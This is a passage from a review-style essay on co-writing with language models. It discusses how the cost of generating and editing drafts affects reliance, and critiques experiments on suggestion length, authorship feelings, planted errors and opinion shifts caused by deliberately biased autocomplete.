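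They also showed that the chooser can rank the chosen draft above an ordinary one up to eight times in nine. So a writer might like nearly every choice she makes, and feel in control, while the text stays close to what the model would have written anyway. Their proof assumes a fixed ranking, though, and a real writer's taste may change as she reads.

A count of bits doesn't measure how much each choice matters. Whether Marta takes the orange may decide the whole story, while "sofa" or "couch" decides almost nothing, yet each can be a one-bit choice. A random 12-character password carries about 79 bits, more than all the choices in the 20 paragraphs, and means nothing. The number of bits limits how precisely someone can specify a text by choosing, but to judge whether the choices matter, a reader has to look at them.

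Counting words instead of bits doesn't solve this problem, and it gives full weight to words that grammar or habit makes nearly inevitable. In the New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang describes art as the result of many choices, around 10,000 for a 10,000-word story but only about 100 for a 100-word prompt. In a passage quoted in *A.I. and Art*, Chiang allows that someone who entered 100,000 words of prompts to get a novel might deserve to be called its author. That makes sense whether we count words or bits, because such a user would have specified a great deal.

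### Recognising a good sentence and producing one

The case against relying on choosing between drafts is that recognising a good sentence is a different skill from producing one. Many people understand a language they can't speak, and most readers can tell that a paragraph is dull without knowing how to fix it. Producing a sentence also forces the writer to decide what she means. Fourie discusses the economist Deirdre McCloskey's view that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Someone who picks the best of eight drafts may never find a flaw in the argument, because the same step can be vague in all eight.

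Memory research gives this some support. Fourie cites a review of 86 studies in which people who generated material remembered it better than people who read it, by about 0.40 standard deviations on average. But most of the studies tested memory for simple verbal material, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex. The studies also don't show that choosing among drafts makes anyone a worse judge of arguments.

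The reply is that editors and curators create things too. thesephist's *Creation is iterated refinement in an infinite option space* describes writing as repeatedly filtering an endless set of possible continuations. Gwern describes people who use generative models as "editors or curators writ large", and janus introduced *language ex machina* as output curated to a high standard. In this view, typing is also choosing, but from a much larger set.

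A good editor not only chooses from what is there but also notices what is missing, and can ask the author for another scene or write a linking sentence. A curator whose only control is a regenerate button may notice the same gap, but can only try again and hope the new version fills it. Curation is closer to authorship when the tool lets people act on what they notice, which is a reason to make editing easy even for those who mostly choose.

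The writer's experience probably matters too. Kreminski (2025) argues in *Endless Forms Most Similar* that when a short prompt produces a long text, the tool has to make most of the creative decisions. Experienced writers are often unwilling to accept those decisions when they clash with their own taste, while novices may treat the machine as an authority and leave more to it. Also, if the draft is better than anything a novice could write, her own sentence will stand out as the weak one, which gives her a reason not to edit even if the interface makes editing effortless.

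### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four predictions about how people will behave:

1. Cheaper generation raises the share of model text that people keep. In the table, unaided writing wins when a draft takes a minute and loses when it takes a second. The effect should level off once generation is nearly instant, because reading then takes most of the time. People may also discard more text, so researchers should measure how much of the finished document came from the model, since counting requests would be misleading.

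2. Cheaper editing raises rewriting. The effect should be strongest when many drafts fail and weakest when nearly all pass. It also matters what people rewrite. Fourie cites a 1994 study in which word processors led writers to revise more often, but a larger share of their revisions left the meaning unchanged. A tool could therefore increase the number of edits without giving the writer much more influence over the content.

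3. People check polished text less. To test this, researchers could plant the same error in a smooth draft and a clumsy one and compare how many people catch it. Simply observing that people read good drafts quickly would not be enough, since good drafts may need less checking.

4. Writers who only choose still follow the options in front of them. If two groups have the same aims but their models lean in different directions, their finished texts should differ in the same directions, even if everyone is free to reject anything. The difference should shrink when writers see more varied options or begin with a firm idea of what they want to say.

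## Experiments that vary how model text is offered and used

Researchers have tested parts of these predictions by comparing versions of a writing tool. Most of their experiments vary the form of the model's text, from a few words to a finished draft, and a few look at how people use that text. The tool comparisons from 2021 to 2024 used GPT-2 or GPT-3. Those models wrote much worse than current ones, so people today would probably change less of a model's text.

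### More options, less rewriting

Showing a writer several options could make her more likely to rewrite, because comparing them helps her notice what is wrong with each, or less likely, because one may already fit. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails, such as birthday wishes to a manager and a request for a job reference. They wrote one without suggestions, and for the others they saw one, three or six phrases at a time. The phrases had at most four words and came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on emails from the energy company Enron.

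| Phrases shown at once | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people accepted a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that people then changed | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Seconds per email | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |

When people had more phrases to choose from, they accepted more of them and changed fewer of those they accepted, though the drop in changes was statistically reliable only between showing one phrase and showing six. Choosing seems to have replaced some rewriting. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where a writer has no reason to edit a draft that already passes.

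People accepted a phrase from only 19% of the six-phrase lists. If each phrase had an independent 10% chance of being right, they would have accepted one from 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). The software put the likeliest phrases first, so the lower ones were less likely to be right. The list also appeared whenever someone paused for a quarter of a second, and many people apparently kept typing without looking at it, in which case extra options could not help.

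Reading the options also took time. People needed 2.4 seconds on average to pick a suggestion when shown one and 5.5 seconds when shown six, and emails took 51 seconds longer to write with six suggestions than with none. The suggestions therefore didn't save time, but people may still have valued them for ideas, since about a fifth of participants said in their comments that the suggestions had inspired them.

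Even four-word suggestions changed what people wrote. In the emails confirming a job interview, parts of the sentence "let me know if you have any questions" were 3 to 10 times as common with suggestions as without. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without suggestions. This partly supports the fourth prediction, that writers follow the options they are shown. Most participants still agreed that they had authored their emails, although those who accepted more suggestions tended to rate their authorship lower.

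Changing a four-word phrase is a small edit, often just deleting a word or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would reorganise a whole page of model text.

### Sentences, paragraphs and finished drafts

Longer suggestions save more typing but leave the writer with more to read and possibly more to fix. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to act as a legislator's staff and answer three letters from constituents. Participants were randomly divided into three groups of 40. One group wrote unaided, another could request sentences from GPT-3 and pick from a list of five, and the third could press a button that put a full draft into the editor.

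People with full drafts finished all three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 15.8 minutes for the sentence group and 16.4 for those who wrote unaided. About 76% of the text in their replies came from the model, compared with 51% in the sentence group. They left the draft unedited in 31 of 120 replies and deleted it to write their own in only two.

The sentence group saved almost no time. They spent nearly four minutes choosing among suggestions, accepted a suggestion only about half the times they asked for one, and still had to plan the reply themselves. They reported a stronger sense of agency than the draft group but were less satisfied with the help. Other people rated the draft group's replies as more helpful than the sentence group's.

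These results support the first prediction, since people kept most of a draft they could get with one click. But they don't show over-reliance. The letters raised common concerns, so a standard reply may have been good enough, and readers liked the replies. Participants also earned the same $5 however long they took, and no real constituent would read what they wrote, so they had little reason to keep improving a decent draft.

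We also can't tell from the study whether the length of the suggestions made the difference, because the defaults differed too. A full draft went straight into the editor and stayed there unless the person removed it, while a sentence entered the reply only if the person picked it.

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) separated these two things better in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*. In their study, 131 people connected with a US university's health system, mostly staff and some patients, each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one unaided, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. For both kinds of suggestion, GPT-3 generated a list of up to five, and text entered the essay only when the writer picked one. Both kinds were equally easy to edit afterwards. Writers could earn up to $9 extra for good work, and the researchers watched their screens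 over video calls to make sure they used no other AI tools.

| Change compared with writing unaided | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, as rated by two people (7-point scale) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No reliable change | About a fifth faster |
| Satisfaction with the essay (20-point scale) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Ownership (20-point scale) | −3.7 | −5.7 |

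Paragraph suggestions made the essays slightly better and quicker to write, but writers felt much less ownership of the essays. Sentence suggestions made the essays slightly worse. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that these suggestions interrupted writers' thinking by making them keep switching between composing their own argument and judging isolated sentences. That is plausible given the time that the sentence group in Fu and colleagues' study spent choosing.

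Writers were less satisfied with suggestions than without them, whereas the people answering constituents had liked getting full drafts. The two studies measured different things, satisfaction with the finished essay in one and with the help in the other. The tasks may also matter, since someone with many routine letters to answer mostly wants to finish them, while someone arguing for an opinion may care more about having made the argument themselves.

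Paragraph suggestions improved essay quality mainly for people who don't write regularly, whose essays scored about half a point higher. Professional writers showed no reliable change, but there were only about seven of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change.

Dhillon and colleagues also counted edits, but their count evidently includes ordinary typing, so it isn't direct evidence about rewriting. The unaided essays had roughly 2,400 edits each, and a 250-word essay is only about 1,500 characters long. People made about 800 fewer edits with paragraph suggestions and about 330 fewer with sentence suggestions. But someone who inserts a ready-made paragraph types less, so her count would fall even if she then rewrote much of it.

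They also report that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions back to writing unaided, which they take as a sign of over-reliance. The design can't support that conclusion. Each person wrote the essays in one of three orders, and in all three the unaided essay came either first or straight after the essay written with paragraph suggestions. If paragraph suggestions improved only the essay at hand, quality would drop at the same point. To detect lasting harm, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote unaided straight after using sentence suggestions, which the study didn't include.

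### When people edit more but feel less like authors

In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) tested the two phone prototypes described earlier. Eighteen people, most of them in their twenties, wrote a birthday greeting and a text about a holiday with each prototype and without AI. Both prototypes used GPT-2. The list version offered three phrases of 8 to 12 words at a time, and the continuous version added a word every second.

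People edited more with the continuous version, even though its text stayed in the message unless they removed it. GPT-2 often wrote things they didn't mean, so they had to keep correcting it. Defaults therefore don't always make people passive, because default text is hard to reject only when it is good enough to keep. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, so people using the same interface today might correct much less.

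People typed more with the continuous version than with the list, but they felt less strongly that the text was theirs. This is a problem for measuring active work by counting edits. A writer who spends five minutes removing mistakes from someone else's birthday greeting is active in one sense, but may add nothing she wanted to say.

The experiment is too small to give reliable estimates, with only 18 people and two short texts per version. The versions also differed in who took the lead, so the experiment can't show whether authorship fell because of the corrections or because the software was doing the writing.

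### Controls that did nothing

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'* (Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor, 2025) shows a gap between writers' sense of control and their actual influence on the text. The researchers built three writing programs that worked in nearly the same way. Each asked GPT-3.5 to continue the writer's text with another paragraph. One looked like a chat with a robot, another had a single button with a sparkling quill, and the third had menus for tone and style, plus sliders for creativity and verbosity. The menus and sliders had no effect on the text.

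The researchers randomly assigned each of 18 writers, half of them professionals, to use one program for 15 minutes, then interviewed them. Five of the six people whose program had sliders and menus saw these as an important way to control the text. One said that being able to adjust the settings made users more confident. Another turned down the creativity and verbosity halfway through and noticed that it didn't seem to do much.

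A novelist in the study compared the experience to a story about pancake mix in the 1950s. As he told it, people felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg. The mix didn't need the egg, but adding it made the pancakes feel homemade. A slider that does nothing contributes even less than the egg, which does become part of the pancakes.

Participants had real control over the text in all three programs because they could delete or rewrite any of it. One woman who used the chat version said she was obviously in control, since she had deleted the sentences she didn't like. Participants disagreed about what made a text theirs. The professionals mostly cared about style and wording, while the others cared more about ideas. Someone who supplies the idea for a story and accepts every paragraph the model writes could therefore feel that the story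 is theirs after an almost entirely passive session.

This study interviewed six people per program, so we can't use it to estimate how common or strong the illusion is. The interviewers also asked people to imagine having more or fewer controls, and some of the praise may have been for controls in general. But a few clear cases are enough to show that feeling in control is poor evidence of influence. The same caution applies to the sense of agency that Fu and colleagues measured with a questionnaire.

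### Being told to copy

The experiments described so far changed the tool and let people use it as they liked. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports*, Yidan Yin and three colleagues instead told people whether and how to use AI. Tkacik (2026) describes the experiment in *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, a Penn State University news release. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management completed a writing task like those in their jobs. The researchers told some to write it themselves, some to work with AI on their own ideas, and some to copy and paste the AI's answer. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

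After the first task, people who had copied AI text reported nearly 20% less ownership than those who had written by hand, nearly 10% less confidence in their own ability, and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas gave about the same ratings as those who had written by hand. Studies have found lower ownership with several generations of models, so it probably isn't just a reaction to bad suggestions.

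People who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result than people who wrote by hand, with ratings up to 29% higher. But once the copiers had to write the second text themselves, their satisfaction with the result fell to 21% below that of people who had written by hand all along. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower. Tkacik doesn't list ownership among the lasting effects, which makes sense because the copiers wrote the second text themselves.

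Yin thinks that people become reluctant to do a task by hand once they have seen how little effort it can take, and that they start to feel replaceable. A simpler explanation for the drop in satisfaction is that people compare their own writing with the model's. Someone who has just submitted a polished text from a model may be disappointed by her own next paragraph, even if it is as good as anything she wrote the week before.

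The main strength of this design is that the researchers decided who copied, so the copiers shouldn't have been lazier or less confident to begin with. But that depends on random assignment, and the release says only that participants "were assigned". The instruction may also have affected the results, since being ordered to paste in a machine's answer could feel demeaning in a way that choosing to do so doesn't. Because participants were told to copy, the experiment can show the effects of copying but not why people choose to do it.

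### Choosing to rely on the model

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) let participants with access to a model choose whether and how to use it. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told the other 45 not to use AI. Of the 55 with access, 12 refused to use the model for their essay, 16 used it lightly, for example to look things up or get advice, and 27 used it heavily. The researchers counted someone as a light user only if that person said the model had written less than 40% of the essay and the chat record was consistent with that.

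Another language model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without access had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people without access were with theirs.

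The model may not have made these people neutral, because they chose to be heavy users. Someone with strong feelings about money may prefer to write the essay herself. Someone who has never thought about the question may hand it to the model, but she might have written a neutral essay anyway. Random assignment decided only who had access to the model, so the comparison between heavy users and everyone without access isn't randomized.

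A fairer comparison would be between all 55 people with access to the model and all 45 without it. If the model had no effect and undecided people used it more, both groups would contain the same share of neutral essays. Light users would then write neutral essays less often than people without access, because the undecided people would be among the heavy users. If the model caused the whole increase among heavy users, and light users wrote as they would have without it, the share of neutral essays would be about 34% higher among the 55 than among the 45, since roughly half of the 55 were heavy users. With so few people, an increase of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

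A little evidence suggests that self-selection isn't the whole explanation. Light users and unaided writers produced essays with similar overall meaning and rated them in much the same way. But such essays can still differ in how firmly they take a side. The statistical evidence for the increase in neutral essays also isn't overwhelming. Abdulhai and colleagues give the p-value as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another. Both are under the usual 0.05 threshold, but neither leaves much room for error in such a small experiment.

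A second part of their research avoids the problem of choice. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments and the students' revisions. They then had three language models revise the same first drafts. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in much the same direction, generally toward supporting self-driving cars.

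This sometimes happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. In its grammar edit, the model reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but it kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

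So a model can change an argument even when user indifference plays no part. But these edits moved the argument toward support, not neutrality, so they don't explain the essays about money. The students also didn't get to review the edits. Some would surely have caught the reversed sentence, but probably only by comparing the two versions closely, which makes asking a model to edit more work than it seems. Other experiments have found that suggestions with a built-in slant can also shift writers' own opinions.

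Short periods of help from a model may also make people try less hard afterwards, although the best evidence comes from tasks other than writing. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had access to GPT-5 for most of a session of about 15 minutes, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. They solved 71% of those problems in the larger fractions experiment, compared with 77% for people who had never had access, and 76% compared with 89% in the reading experiment. They also skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the difference in the larger fractions experiment (10% against 7%) could easily have been chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worse than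 those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the model, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. Those who had access but chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had access, which suggests that more able or motivated participants were more likely to make that choice. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so it is not known whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it would make someone give up on a difficult paragraph.

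### Does any experiment isolate editing cost?

To test whether hard editing makes people passive, an experiment would have to change only how hard editing is.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How hard model text was to change |
|---|---|---|
| Buschek and colleagues | Number of phrases | Same in every version |
| Fu and colleagues | Length, and whether text entered the reply automatically | Same editor, though a full draft gave people more to check |
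| Dhillon and colleagues | Length | Same editor, though a paragraph gave people more to check |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Whether text entered the message automatically | Same phone keyboard, but one version needed more corrections |
| Carrera and colleagues | Appearance of the controls | Same in every version |
| Yin and colleagues, as described by Tkacik | Instructions on how to use AI | Not varied; one group had orders to copy |
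| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money | Access to a model | Not varied |
| Liu and colleagues | Access to a model | Not relevant, as people solved problems |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of how easy the text is to edit. The first four vary how the tool generates or presents text. Lehmann and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because people had to correct more in one version, but they did so because the text suited their purposes less well, and the tool was no harder to edit in. The novelists in Calderwood and colleagues' study compared a tool with editable text to one without, but the editable suggestions were also much shorter. The second prediction, that people rewrite more when editing is easier, is therefore still open.

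Researchers could fairly easily test whether people leave more drafts unedited when editing is harder. They could repeat the constituent-letter experiment, giving everyone the same full drafts and the same regenerate button. Half the participants could click on any word and change it, while the other half would have to send the model an instruction and wait for a new version. If 26% of drafts stayed unedited when editing was easy, as in Fu and colleagues' study, and 40% when it was hard, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group, each answering one letter, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

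An experiment could plant the same faults in every draft, give one group a tool that makes editing harder, count the faults each group leaves in, and then ask people which ones they had noticed. If difficult editing makes people passive, the group with the harder tool should leave in more faults that they had noticed. If people mostly leave in faults they never noticed, making editing easier won't help much, because the problem starts with how they read the draft.

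## What keystroke records show about writing with suggestions

A keystroke record stores each key press, each suggestion that appeared and each word the writer accepted, along with the time. It can therefore show whether the writer thought of a point before or after the software suggested it, which a finished essay can't. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) used such records to replay 19 people's writing sessions to them and ask what they had been thinking. The researchers also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. They concluded that people who write with suggestions spend much of their effort judging the model's ideas, which leaves less for coming up with their own.

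### An assistant with an opinion

In both parts of the study, people wrote a post for a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Some people in the earlier experiment wrote unaided. Everyone else saw text from an assistant appear at the cursor, letter by letter, when they paused for a second or two. They could accept it one word at a time with the Tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing, which made the text disappear.

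Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They randomly assigned writers to one of two versions of an assistant built on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. They made the bias strong deliberately, to find out how much influence such a tool could have. With their first instructions, the model's suggestions agreed with writers who argued firmly for the other side, so they had the software insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Few commercial tools push one side this hard, so ordinary autocomplete probably has smaller effects.

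### Three stages

The interviews began as soon as people finished writing. The interviewer paused the replay where a suggestion had appeared and asked what the writer had been planning to say. This helps people remember, though they may still have made up a sensible reason for something they did without thinking. Bhat and colleagues describe three stages.

The first is what they call attention capture. The suggestion often arrived while the writer was still working out a sentence, and it was hard not to read because it appeared at the cursor. One trained writer disliked this so much that they typed faster to stop suggestions from appearing.

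Inclusion by agreement comes next. Writers asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than working out what they think about social media. Many set a low standard. One accepted sentences as long as they didn't contradict the rest of the post. Another took the polished wording as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. Some also became less careful, as people often do with automation. Two writers read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

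In the last stage, personalisation, writers made the accepted text sound more like their own. They swapped "however" for "but" or added an example from their lives, and usually kept the model's point. One writer deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. Without that word, the sentence is no longer a claim about the balance between the two, but the deletion would look trivial in a count of edited words.

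Suggestions could matter even when people rejected them. Two writers who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments to its points.

The interviews also complicate Reynolds and McDonell's claim that people become passive when text is hard to edit. Accepted text went into an ordinary editor, where it was easy to edit, and several people said they felt comfortable accepting a sentence because they could always change it later. Easy editing may therefore lead people to accept more text as well as rewrite more of it. The study can't test this because everybody used the same editor.

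### Text, time and topics

The 1,291 sessions show how much text people accepted and how little time it saved them.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the essay from the model | – | 31% |
| Average writing time | 269 seconds | 248–250 seconds |
| Median writing time | 237 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Time with a suggestion on screen | 72 seconds (simulated) | 109–112 seconds |

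The median writer accepted 28 suggested words in a 112-word essay. Typing those words at 40 words a minute would take 42 seconds, but the median writing time fell by only 24 seconds. The average saving was about 20 seconds, compared with about 83 if writing time had fallen in proportion to the text people accepted. This second comparison is less fair, because people still have to read the question and decide what to say, however much text they accept.

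Some of the missing time probably went into reading. Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been on screen for a total of 72 seconds during the unaided writers' pauses. People with the assistant had suggestions on screen for about 40 seconds longer. The researchers attribute the difference to evaluating suggestions, though people may have spent part of it waiting for the letters to appear.

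Uneven exclusions also weaken the time comparison. Before the analysis, the researchers removed incomplete records and people with unusually long or short sessions or pauses. This excluded 17% of the people with an assistant but only 9% of those without, so the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

To study ideas, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and news. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were 3.97 times as high. The odds were 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only text that people had typed themselves. Suppose 20% of people would mention bullying without seeing a suggestion about it. At 3.97 times those odds, about 50% would mention it, and at 1.65 times, about 29% would.

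### Who brought up the topic?

These ratios don't show that the suggestions gave people the topics, because the model continues whatever the writer has typed. If someone writes "My sister can't sleep without checking her phone", the next suggestion will probably be about addiction. The record then contains both a suggestion and self-written text about addiction, even though the writer raised the topic first.

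Popular topics cause a similar problem. Both the model and many people who write about social media mention keeping up with friends, so their topics would often match even if nobody read the suggestions. People who write longer posts also tend to see more suggestions and cover more topics. The two ratios don't adjust for any of this.

Jakesch and colleagues' data show that writers influenced the suggestions. The assistant argued its assigned side in 86% of the sentences it wrote in full, but in only 62% of those it finished after the writer had begun them.

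Writers were randomly assigned a critical or favourable assistant, so the groups should have started with much the same ideas, and the assistant is the most likely reason for large differences in what they wrote. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends and family. But the topics each writer saw weren't randomly assigned, so 3.97 and 1.65 don't measure causal effects.

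The differences between the groups also include text that people accepted from the model, and accepting one-sided sentences naturally makes an essay one-sided. The more interesting claim is that suggestions change what people then write themselves. To test it, researchers could compare how much each group typed unaided about the same topic. They could also use the times in the records to count only text that a writer typed after the first suggestion on a topic, leaving out topics the writer had already raised. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal and recommend causal studies next.

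### Writers who ask for suggestions

Names are easier to trace to their source than topics. In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded 63 crowd workers writing 830 stories and 615 essays with GPT-3. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions contained a name not yet in the text, and writers later reused a fifth of those names. One writer accepted a sentence that mentioned a Dr. John, then built the plot around a shapeshifter who plans to take over Dr. John's patients. Since the name wasn't in the text until the model supplied it, the writer almost certainly got it from the model.

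Writers reused names in this way after only about 3% of accepted suggestions. But this count leaves out characters the writer later calls only "he" or "she", and ideas that don't involve a name.

In this study, writers saw suggestions only when they pressed Tab, and could then pick from a list of up to five. They accepted one 72% of the time, compared with 19% for the six-phrase lists that appeared automatically in Buschek and colleagues' email experiment. Writers who requested suggestions presumably wanted them, and the instructions also told them to collaborate with the system, so the high acceptance rate is poor evidence that people defer to the model. The writers still wrote 73% of the final text themselves.

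Other tools with short suggestions have produced similar shares. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), the model wrote 28% to 30% of the final draft, close to the 27% in CoAuthor and the 31% in Bhat and colleagues' data. The share can be higher, though, and was 51% for people using sentence suggestions in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

Writers in the CoAuthor study also used the same tool very differently. Lee and colleagues scored how evenly a writer and the model took turns. Someone who typed nine stretches of text and accepted one suggestion would score 0.2, and an even split would score 1. One writer averaged about 0.45 and another less than 0.1. Scores varied much more between writers than between writing prompts, which suggests that an interface only partly determines how actively people use it.

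### How much do people edit what they accept?

Lee and colleagues approximated editing by counting deletions and cursor movements over the whole session. This count includes people fixing their own typing mistakes, and the study doesn't report how often people changed a suggestion after accepting it. The count had almost no correlation with ownership (0.1). The share of the text that people had written themselves correlated weakly with ownership (0.3), accounting for about 9% of its variation.

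*Modifying AI, Enhancing Essays* (2024) uses the CoAuthor records to compare accepting suggestions with modifying them. According to its subtitle, active engagement improves writing. But the writers chose how much to modify. Skilled or motivated writers may both modify more and write better essays, in which case telling others to modify more might not help them.

*Who Owns the Text?* reports that people made fewer edits with suggestions than without but took about as long, and interprets this as a shift of effort from wording to decisions about content. Another possible explanation, which also applies to Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, is that people made fewer edits because they typed less. A high count can also mislead. For example, Lehmann and colleagues recorded about four times as many backspaces with a phone prototype that wrote continuously as in unaided writing.

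Planting errors in the suggestions gives a clearer measure. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) describes a modified version of the CoAuthor tool that puts a spelling or grammar error into two of every five suggestions, so researchers can count the errors that people accept and leave in. The method works less well for weak arguments, because people can disagree about which ones need fixing.

According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), no public dataset captures the most passive way of working, in which people paste in a whole model-written text and edit it lightly. The researchers had to simulate 400 such sessions, in which pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document. Completely unaided writing is also rare in CoAuthor, at 56 of 1,447 sessions. These records therefore mostly cover people who take some text from the model and write the rest, and can't be used to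 estimate how common wholesale reliance is.

### From the essay to the writer's opinion

Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant changed what people believed. They randomly assigned 1,506 people to write posts with an assistant favourable to social media, an assistant critical of it, or no assistant. Another 500 people judged the opinion expressed in each sentence of the posts. Writers without an assistant argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good and in 38% that it is bad.

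People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% with the favourable assistant.

Participants earned $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, so they may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. Convenience seems to explain part of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so the fast group would include many people who accepted a lot. The shift among slower writers suggests that haste wasn't the only cause.

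In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. People took the survey soon after writing, so it doesn't show whether their new opinions lasted.

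Changing one's mind in this way isn't necessarily over-reliance. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Still, these writers were assigned an assistant at random, and an equally thoughtful person with the other assistant would have seen mostly opposing points.

AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the team later found the same effect on another topic. In a larger study, published in Science Advances in March 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, biased autocomplete moved people's answers almost half a point on a five-point scale toward the assistant's position.

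The shift also appeared among people who used none of the suggested text. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts this group at roughly 30%. They chose to accept nothing, so comparing them with unaided writers is not a randomised test. Still, self-selection seems unlikely to explain the shift. People in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant, so those who accepted nothing should, if anything, have started further from its position.

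Reading new arguments doesn't seem to explain the whole effect either. PsyPost reports that autocomplete influenced people more than a static list of the same arguments did. One possible explanation is that autocomplete presents an argument while someone is forming their own sentence, and they may then spend time agreeing with it, answering it or finding an example for it. This fits what Bhat and colleagues heard in their interviews.

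The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Perhaps a general warning gives people too little to act on. Someone who knows that the suggestions lean against the death penalty still has to think of the arguments in favour, and a suggestion they already agree with won't look like bias.

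As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before asking a model for help, according to Science News Explores. This makes sense if people follow suggestions mainly when they don't yet know what they want to say, but the warning experiments didn't test it.

### Can people feel in control and still be influenced?

The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in control. One said they could take back a sentence they disagreed with, but acknowledged that the post had moved away from their original neutral position. Another said the suggestions hadn't influenced them at all, because they had rejected some.

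Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment had control in an important sense, since nothing entered their posts without their approval. About one in four accepted no suggestions, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Only about one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post. By the definitions used here, most of them were not working passively.

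But a writer who can reject any suggestion still doesn't choose which ideas the assistant raises. Bhat and colleagues compare this to a newspaper that influences what its readers think about by choosing which stories to cover. Readers can disagree with every article about crime and still think about crime more because they read them. The writers were right to feel that they could reject suggestions, but they could infer little from that feeling about where their ideas had come from.

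It is harder to show how many people misjudged the assistant's influence on them. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, 34% of people who shared the assistant's view said that it had inspired or changed their argument, as did about 20% of those who disagreed with it. Most of the people who denied being influenced could still be right, because the share of people calling social media good rose by only ten percentage points, which could happen if one person in ten changed their answer and nobody else moved. Small nudges to nearly everyone could also produce that rise, and we can't tell from averages which happened.

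People's judgements of the suggestions are stronger evidence, because the researchers knew that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. In the larger study, three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions also called them balanced and reasonable. Many people therefore missed a strong slant, although we can't tell exactly how much it influenced each of them.

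### Measuring how much of a suggestion people use

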